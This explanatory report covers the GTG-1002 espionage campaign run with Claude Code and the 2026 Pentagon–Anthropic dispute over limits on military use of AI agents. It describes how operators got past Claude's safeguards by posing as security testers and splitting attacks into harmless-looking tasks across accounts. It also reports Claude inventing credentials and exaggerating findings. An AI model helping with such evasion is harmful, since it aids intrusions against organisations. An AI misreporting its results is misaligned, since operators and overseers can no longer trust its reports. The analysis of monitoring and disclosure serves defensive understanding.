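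Anthropic gives two accounts of what people had to approve when Claude used stolen credentials. In its overview, people authorised the use of the credentials to move through a network. In its description of the fourth phase, they only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second account is right, Claude could enter many less sensitive systems without human approval.

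These approval gates served the attackers by letting an operator catch errors, avoid wasting a hard-won break-in and choose what the intelligence service wanted. Such gates can protect the public only if the person giving approval is trying to do so, which limits their use as a general safeguard.

### How much of the work people did

In the break-in example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. The operator's share of the total time was therefore between just under 1% (2 minutes out of 242) and about 14% (10 minutes out of 70). Longer runs probably produced more to review, and if the shortest review went with the shortest run and the longest review with the longest run, the share was only 3 or 4%. The overall range is almost the same in the database example, where Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

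Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Graham's written testimony applies the 80 to 90% to the campaign's tasks; in the rest, people reviewed Claude's output and directed it. The figures look inconsistent with the examples because a count of tasks gives a two-minute approval the same weight as an hour of scanning.

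The two examples show how large the difference can be. In the break-in, Claude did five tasks and the operator did one, a review with an approval, so the operator did one task in six, or 17%. In the database example, Claude did nine steps and the operator again did one review with an approval, or 10% of the total. Anthropic has not published how it counted, but both results fall within its range even though the operator spent only minutes on each job.

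The campaign also included work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets and starting each attack. Time is also a poor measure of effort, because an hour of Claude's work may replace many hours of a person's. Klein and Graham both estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude. Graham compared it to a team of ten under one human manager, which would make the manager one worker in eleven, or 9%. That is close to the lower end of Anthropic's range, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from the same company.

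All of these figures seem to omit the largest human contribution. Klein told CyberScoop that building the framework was "the hardest part of this entire system" and took a lot of human work. The group also had to connect Claude to its tools and set up servers. Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it could not measure planning meetings, programming done elsewhere or analysts reading the stolen files. The human share of the whole operation was therefore probably higher than 10 to 20%. But the group had to build the framework only once and could then use it against all 30 targets and any later ones.

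The savings in labour are still large. If each of the four to six decisions took 2 to 20 minutes, as in the examples, an operator needed between 8 minutes and two hours to approve an entire attack, and could supervise several in a day. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly said in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work, while "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

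Anthropic also cites Claude's speed as proof that it acted autonomously. Its post originally described thousands of requests per second, then was corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person to have typed each request, but a simple script can send requests just as quickly, so the speed does not show how much Claude decided.

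The hackers' working hours suggest that the campaign depended on people more than its speed implies. According to Klein, the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, and Graham added that they stopped for lunch. This is the pattern one would expect if the system needed an operator's attention every few hours. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, warned that agents free an attacker from the need for food or sleep, and that may well happen in later campaigns.

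### A programming tool instead of custom malware

GTG-1002 bought access to Claude Code, a product for programmers, and connected it mainly to open-source security tools, including network scanners and password crackers, which companies use to test their own defences. The group's own code mostly joined these pieces together, whereas Stuxnet's developers wrote an elaborate program for one kind of industrial equipment. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic concluded that cyber capabilities increasingly come from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation".

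Claude Code could do this because hacking has a lot in common with programming, as University of Melbourne researcher Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Murray therefore did not find the basic achievement very surprising. But the work went well beyond programming. Claude looked up a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, interpreted the response, judged which documents would interest an intelligence service and wrote reports for the operators. An ordinary scanner can find vulnerabilities but cannot assess a company's trade secrets. Previously, the group would have needed separate programs for these jobs and people to do the parts that software could not.

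Anthropic predicted that less experienced groups with fewer resources could carry out large attacks of this kind. This is plausible, but GTG-1002 is weak evidence for it, since Anthropic describes the group as professionally coordinated and well resourced. The operation still required someone to build a framework good enough to manage attacks on many networks at once.

Earlier cases suggest that the change was rapid. Klein said that in March 2025 hackers were still copying answers from the chatbot as they tried to write malware and phishing emails. After Claude Code's release, they used it to write scripts faster. In June, Anthropic identified what it called "vibe hacking", named after "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it. In that case, the attacker started with compromised VPNs, which employees use to reach an office network remotely,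 and people directed the operation closely. On 27 August, Anthropic published its last threat report before GTG-1002. That month it also disclosed that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam.

In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, Claude gained access to networks itself, and people intervened much less often even though the campaign was larger. The five groups in the February 2024 reports had asked a chatbot questions and done the hacking themselves. Nineteen months later, a state-linked group was using Claude to do most of the technical work.

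Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the same hearing that government-backed hackers had until recently used generative AI mostly for research, troubleshooting and writing. Over the past year, Google had also found malicious programs that called on language models while running, to write new functions or disguise their own code. Hansen described this development as "still nascent". His testimony supports Anthropic's view of the direction of change but does not confirm its figures for GTG-1002.

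### Innocent-looking tasks

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, and obvious ones usually fail. When Murray asked Claude Code for a program he could use for hacking, it refused. The operators got past this training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity companies that were testing a client's defences. Companies do pay for these penetration tests, and the testers look for weaknesses in much the same way as criminals.

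The operators also divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Security engineers routinely ask for a list of the services on a server or a check of whether a password works. The instance of Claude that received such a request did not see the rest of the operation. The group spread the tasks over many accounts and routed its connections through a network that hid their origin, so no single account showed the whole operation either.

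At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner objected that a request to find vulnerabilities should trigger an immediate warning. Blocking every such request would also block the people trying to fix the vulnerabilities. Treating each request as a warning sign is more practical, provided somebody can examine the pattern across thousands of them. Anthropic eventually did this. Graham said it used classifiers (models trained to recognise suspicious activity) and rules that search for known patterns, and that one of these systems prompted a human investigation.

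Anthropic could investigate the campaign because Claude, unlike the Llama model behind ChatBIT, runs on computers that its developer can monitor. Afterward, the company improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It also shared its findings with other AI laboratories, since the group could try the same methods on their models.

The way the work was split up also shows why general software is harder to judge than a narrow program. Symantec's researchers worked out what Stuxnet was for by taking it apart and finding code that changed the speed of particular motors. An investigator would have learned almost nothing about GTG-1002's purpose from Claude Code's abilities. The purpose was evident from which targets the operators chose and how they combined the tasks, and most of that information was in the framework or known only to them.

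### Invented passwords

Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which reduced the time they saved. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Murray suggests that such errors may explain why only a few of about 30 targets were breached. That is possible, but hard to judge without knowing how often the same group succeeds with human hackers. Some targets may have had good defences, and Anthropic may have interrupted other attacks before they finished. In espionage, a few successes against governments and technology companies can also make up for many failures.

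Claude stayed within its mandate even when its results were false. The operators chose the target organisations, set the task and decided when an attack could advance. They let Claude choose many of the steps, including which systems to explore once it was inside a network. Anthropic reports no case in which Claude attacked an organisation the operators had not selected or advanced an attack without their approval.

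The operators lied to Claude about the purpose of the work and broke Anthropic's rules for customers, but Claude did roughly what they asked. The harm came from misuse rather than from an agent exceeding its orders, so the case offers little evidence on whether agents stay in scope when no one is trying to misuse them. Researchers began to test that more directly in 2026.

### What outsiders could and could not check

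Many security specialists were unimpressed by the report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic released no *indicators of compromise*, traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Companies that investigate a break-in usually release these so that others can search their own networks for them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and described only standard techniques that existing products could detect.

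Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators privately to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements. The company also said it had notified affected organisations. This answers part of the criticism, but a chemical manufacturer outside those arrangements still could not search its own records for signs of the campaign, and independent researchers could not use the indicators to test Anthropic's account.

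According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, the 80 to 90% figure also attracted scepticism. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it had not told defenders which tasks the AI had sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, how often people had intervened, or how reliable the output had been. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests in its own records, which outsiders cannot examine. Graham repeated the figure to Congress under oath, which makes deliberate exaggeration less likely but does not replace an independent check. SC Media noted that for claims this large, security specialists normally look for technical indicators, third-party validation and government statements, all of which can take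 time.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the report. It sells the model it was describing as powerful, and it used the report to recommend that security teams adopt AI for defence. Graham used the case to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But the company admitted that hackers had used its product to break into businesses and government agencies, that its safeguards had missed them for up to two weeks, and that Claude had invented results. Those admissions make the basic account fairly credible. They give much less support to the precise percentages, which are also the claims that make Claude look most capable.

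The attribution to China is harder to assess. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in November but did not give its reasons in the report. Klein and Graham later cited the network that hid the group's connections, overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. They also cited the group's office hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. Hackers can imitate a working day fairly easily. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose.

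China rejected the accusation. Asked about it the day after publication, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposed hacking (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). His denial is not much evidence either way, since he said he did not know the details. The attribution remains one company's judgement, supported by consistent circumstantial evidence.

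Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have run a private model, whereas using Claude made detection likely, and she suggested that the hackers wanted Washington to notice. Graham said they used an American model because American models were the best available. His explanation fits the known facts better, even though it also suited his argument about chips. The group went to considerable trouble to hide its connections and divide its work among accounts, which suggests that it wanted to avoid detection.

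Congress treated the report as a turning point before anyone had settled these questions. The House Committee on Homeland Security's (2025) letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to testify cites only the company's report and a Wall Street Journal article. The committee's accompanying announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), describes the operation in its headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", a fair summary of what Klein had told CyberScoop. At the hearing three weeks later, Magaziner called the operation the first known AI-powered cyberattack by the Chinese government "against our country". Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", and Anthropic's report does not say how many, if any, were American.

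## 2026: the dispute over who limits a general model in military use

Project Maven's first software could only label objects in video, but a general-purpose model isn't limited to one kind of task. One analyst can ask Claude to summarise intercepted messages from abroad, and a colleague can use the same copy to build profiles of people in Ohio from phone-location records bought from a data broker.

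Any limits on a general model must come from its training or its contract. Training makes a model refuse some requests and do some jobs badly, while a contract can forbid uses that the model could perform well. The developer trains the model and usually drafts the terms of use, which gives a software company unusual influence over military decisions. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over this in public and in two courts.

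### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a separate version called Claude Gov, under looser terms than ordinary customers had. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that by January 2026 these terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's published exceptions banned "malicious" cyber operations, but the ban apparently did not cover attacks the government ordered. The terms never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

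In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made this a general policy in his AI strategy, which required "any lawful use" wording in every department contract for AI services.

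Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the two exchanged draft contract wording from early December to early March. Amodei's argument on weapons was mostly technical. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for a job in which mistakes could be so grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A rule against deliberate misuse would not prevent such an out-of-scope action.

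The Pentagon's clause permits more than its wording may suggest. It would let the department use Claude in an autonomous weapon, because the department's own policy does not prohibit such weapons. The department could also rewrite that policy.

Michael later told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross either line. In his view, this gave the company an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court described the same proposal as an offer to allow exceptions. Under either description, the military would have needed a supplier's approval to cross the lines, and a commander with minutes to act could reasonably object to that.

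### The blacklisting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

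Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

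The ban on contractors was a heavier penalty than the loss of the 2025 award, of which the Pentagon had initially obligated little. Anthropic presented evidence in court that cancellations could total hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The written justification came after the announcement. Michael warned in a four-page memo dated 2 March that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and described the model as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a hostile party.

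### OpenAI's agreement and the move off Claude

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI accepted the lawful-purposes clause, but said the agreement still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would provide the models only through the cloud and run the safety software itself.

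By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had accepted much the same limits from OpenAI that it was punishing Anthropic for. Both companies' accounts could be accurate if OpenAI's limits mostly restated existing law and policy. Such limits would add little protection if the law or policy changed. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion carries limited weight, but outsiders cannot test the safety layer themselves.

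On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven firms to put their AI on its classified networks, and Oracle then became the eighth. Under Hegseth's January policy, each agreement should include the any-lawful-use clause. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon depends less on any one of them, and each developer has less power to insist on limits because the department can take its work to a competitor.

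Meanwhile, the department was removing Claude from its systems. On 5 March its chief information officer had ordered all Anthropic products removed within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activity. Estimates in September put the migration at about 90% complete. That percentage is hard to interpret because removing a chatbot from a menu is much easier than replacing a model inside a contractor's analysis software.

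Even a complete migration would not remove everything made with Claude's help. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that the Justice Department, while defending one of the designations in court, said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. In April, according to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities.

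### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in two courts. Section 3252 of the military procurement code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. This difference largely explains why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

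The California court, which heard the challenge to the Section 3252 designation, provisionally blocked it on 26 March (Anthropic, 2026) and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it did not trust the company. The judge found that Hegseth had exceeded the statute and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

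The FASCSA case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during "an active military conflict", the war with Iran. The military was reportedly using Claude in that war, as it had in Venezuela. On 25 September the judges upheld the designation by two votes to one.

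Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Their test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

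The majority's evidence was uneven. It cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on training and possible updates. The argument about training is sound but limited. The argument about updates is weaker, because Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model remotely. It has to supply a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

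The courts also disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. majority's argument, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), is that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, but the Pentagon kept buying from it and seeking more business until it refused the contract term. This convincingly explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it is a much less convincing explanation of Hegseth's attempt to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, one of the actions the California court considered.

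The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for the department, but the California injunction against the broader measures still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for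 that forecast, and the court had announced no decision by early December.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case does not depend on Anthropic being malicious. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. case. The institute argued that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. A supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, therefore creates a risk to operations even if it means no harm. A company can also change its terms or owners, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. The D.C. majority found it reasonable to fear that soldiers may die if a model refuses a request during a battle.

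This is a good argument for choosing another supplier, which Anthropic never opposed. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude. The argument is weaker when applied to domestic surveillance, because voters cannot easily hold officials to account for programmes the officials keep secret.

Anthropic's case rests on a developer's knowledge of its own product. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that he was not second-guessing its conduct of operations. Similarly, a helicopter maker can publish a maximum altitude without claiming command of the air force. This argument suits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because it thought the law was out of date, a political judgement that a software company has no special authority to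 make.

A developer also has incomplete knowledge of how its model performs in use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model on prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. It also cannot see what users ask the model afterwards. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model failed in the company's own tests, but the military is better placed to see how it fails in use.

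Some of the judges' remarks in the government's favour also support Anthropic's caution. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They suggested this could justify excluding Claude. But the models that replaced Claude are black boxes too, and unpredictability is at least as good a reason not to let a language model decide when to fire.

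### What a contract can do on a classified network

Anthropic protects its ordinary commercial models in three ways, and all three are different on the Pentagon's systems.

| Protection | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model refuse some requests | Remains in the model, which Anthropic has tailored to government work |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot intervene |
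| Usage policy | Anthropic can look for violations and close accounts | Has fewer restrictions, and Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses the model |

The California court described the usage policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's espionage campaign because the hackers were using models it could monitor. If a Pentagon office had used Claude Gov to profile Americans, the company could not have seen the prompts or shut the model down.

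A contract can still restrain people who intend to obey it. Officials have lawyers and auditors, and the Pentagon spent three months trying to remove two restrictions, which suggests that it did not feel free to ignore them. A breach might also give the supplier grounds to sue or to withhold its next model, but only if someone tells the supplier about it. A stronger contract could require the department to record how it uses the model and show those records to an inspector with the right security clearance.

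If OpenAI's arrangement works as the company describes, software under OpenAI's control can block a request before the model carries it out, which is a stronger safeguard than a promise. But Michael's memo attributed nearly the same power to Anthropic, which did not have it. A department that objects to a supplier interfering during an operation has the same reason to object to OpenAI's safety software, at least if that software ever blocks something a commander wants.

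Training is the only protection that stays with the model wherever it runs, but it is imprecise. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from public health researchers, yet GTG-1002 got it to help with espionage by posing as security testers. A model often cannot determine from a list of names and phone records whether the people are Americans or whether a court has approved the search.

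After the D.C. ruling, a developer that trains such limits into a model also risks exclusion from defence work. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that this would discourage companies from building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. It is too early to see such an effect, but the risk of exclusion gives developers a clear incentive to leave safeguards out.

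Contract terms offer even less protection against an agent's own mistakes. Both "all lawful uses" and a ban on mass surveillance govern what people may use the model for. Suppose an officer lawfully asks an agent to trace a foreign target's contacts, and the agent also collects the records of thousands of Americans. The officer may have kept to the contract, and the agent is not a party to it. Preventing this requires restricting the databases and tools the agent can reach, which on a classified network is the job of the Pentagon and the contractors who run the agent framework.

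## 2026: language-model agents in military planning and targeting

By September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used a language model on its office network, and a smaller group had access to one in the software that helps them find and strike targets. Officials use the word "agents" in both settings for tools with very different abilities. Many of the agents on office computers cannot send an email, while others are meant to search live intelligence and give commanders options for acting on it.

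### A strategy built on speed

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, is mostly about speed. Hegseth named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. Three of them concern language models or agents. GenAI.mil would offer commercial models to all military and civilian personnel, Enterprise Agents would automate administrative work, and Agent Network would develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

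Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He was probably using "alignment" as AI researchers do, to mean that a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend, but he could also have meant agreement among the department's own offices. He told officials to remove "blockers" in testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

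He also wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. A new general-purpose model may behave differently from the last one on thousands of tasks, and a month is long enough to check only a few. The strategy does not mention the department's ethical principles for AI, an omission Defense One highlighted in its headline, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

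### Agent Network

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The announcement names two suppliers, Palantir and the agent-coordination software company Lumbra, but does not specify the data feeds or language models. The partners were the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, was not among them, so the launch is not evidence that Agent Network was used in that war.

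The announcement contains no worked example, but its description suggests how the agents might respond when a radar that has been silent for weeks starts transmitting. One agent detects the signal, another looks for recent satellite images of the site, and a third works out which aircraft could reach it. The commander then sees a short list of options: watch the radar, jam it or bomb it.

The Pentagon promises that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. In effect, a commander must approve any strike. But by then the agents have already chosen which signal matters, which images to show and which options to leave out. If they miss a school beside a radar, the commander may approve a strike without knowing the school is there. The promised "seconds" also cover only the agents' part of the work. The time and evidence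 the commander gets matter at least as much as the agents' speed.

MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists military decision-making and "predictive targeting" as the network's first uses, with people in "supervisory roles". Supervision is a weaker control than approval because a supervisor can let a process run and intervene if something looks wrong. Intervening is difficult when the process takes seconds.

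Some specialists doubt that agents can do such work reliably. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each token it produces. If a task needs more operations than that, the model cannot work out the answer and may invent one. For example, finding the shortest route through 12 sites by comparing every possible order means checking about 479 million of them. Sikka's limit applies to a model working alone. An agent can pass the calculation to an ordinary program, so its reliability depends heavily on which calculations the designers leave to the model.

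The Pacific and European commands had already tried agents for planning, in a project called Thunderforge. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the time saved, but that is a supplier's figure and does not measure the quality of the plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised public discussion of AI in military decisions for resting on "mostly vague notions" of how anyone would use it. It examined two specific jobs, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. It judged that software could speed up both jobs and reduce the number of people they need, but would bring new risks. Both would probably be better places to start than targeting, because neither involves an agent proposing whom to attack.

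### What language models add to Maven

The Maven Smart System puts intelligence about possible targets and information about friendly forces on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in drone or satellite footage and marks it with a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user then selects the target and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel. An algorithm ranks the options, and the user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system.

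The image classifier and the ranking algorithm are narrow systems, and a person checks the label, selects the target and gives the order, so none of these steps needs a language model.

Language models let analysts ask questions about all this material in plain English. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models could also look for patterns in thousands of detections, help interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. Palantir's internal documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for analysing uploaded documents and another for building assistants with access to an organisation's information and tools. A third lets people without programming skills build functions that call a language model.

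This makes the output harder for a person to check. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it. But with a model's conclusion that three weeks of truck movements suggest an attack, the analyst has to either trust it or spend days going through thousands of detections.

An unnamed official told Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Project Maven, that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. But the best documented improvement is older. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Claude supplied Maven's language-model features until at least early 2026, and Palantir announced Claude's arrival on classified networks only in November 2024. The gain in those exercises therefore seems to have come from narrow software and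 a shared map rather than language models.

### Venezuela and Iran

According to press reports based on unnamed sources and summarised by CSIS, the Pentagon used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran, and through an unspecified Palantir system in the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the former president of Venezuela. Neither claim includes much detail about Claude's role. It could have summarised intercepted messages, translated documents or suggested targets, and these uses carry very different risks.

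Officials have confirmed less on the record. In September, Emil Michael told reporters that all Maven and other Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This confirmed that Claude had been running in Maven, but not what anyone asked it to do during a strike. Michael added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral reviewer.

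Within months, the Pentagon replaced Claude with two other language models in its main targeting software. Users who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong now had to learn how the new models behaved, and under the strategy's 30-day rule they would have to do this again with every major release.

CSIS says the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, the most frequently quoted figure from the war and ten times what was possible before the system existed. Planners may have picked many of the targets months or years earlier, so the strike rate of about one every 86 seconds does not show when the targets were chosen or that a machine chose them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI in these strikes obscure the deeper question of how quickly armed forces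 are trading deliberation for speed.

Not every AI tool in the war was a language model. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, on machine-learning tools that his service used in combat. Epic Fury was the American name for the operation. Conley's description fits a narrow system as well as it fits a language model.

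### GenAI.mil and its hundreds of thousands of agents

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On 10 March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which sets up an agent from a user's description of the job in ordinary language. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a way to automate repetitive administrative tasks without programming. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August, also for unclassified work, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

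Official counts of the Pentagon's AI agents are hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports over 103,000 agents by mid-April. On 1 May, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* claimed more than 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents". If both counts are right, the number of agents at least doubled in about two weeks, after taking five weeks to reach 103,000. But Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that at the end of June Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, cited only "more than 100,000" agents and 1.7 million users. The May figure may have included copies and abandoned drafts, or an official may have rounded up. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, later put the total above half a million.

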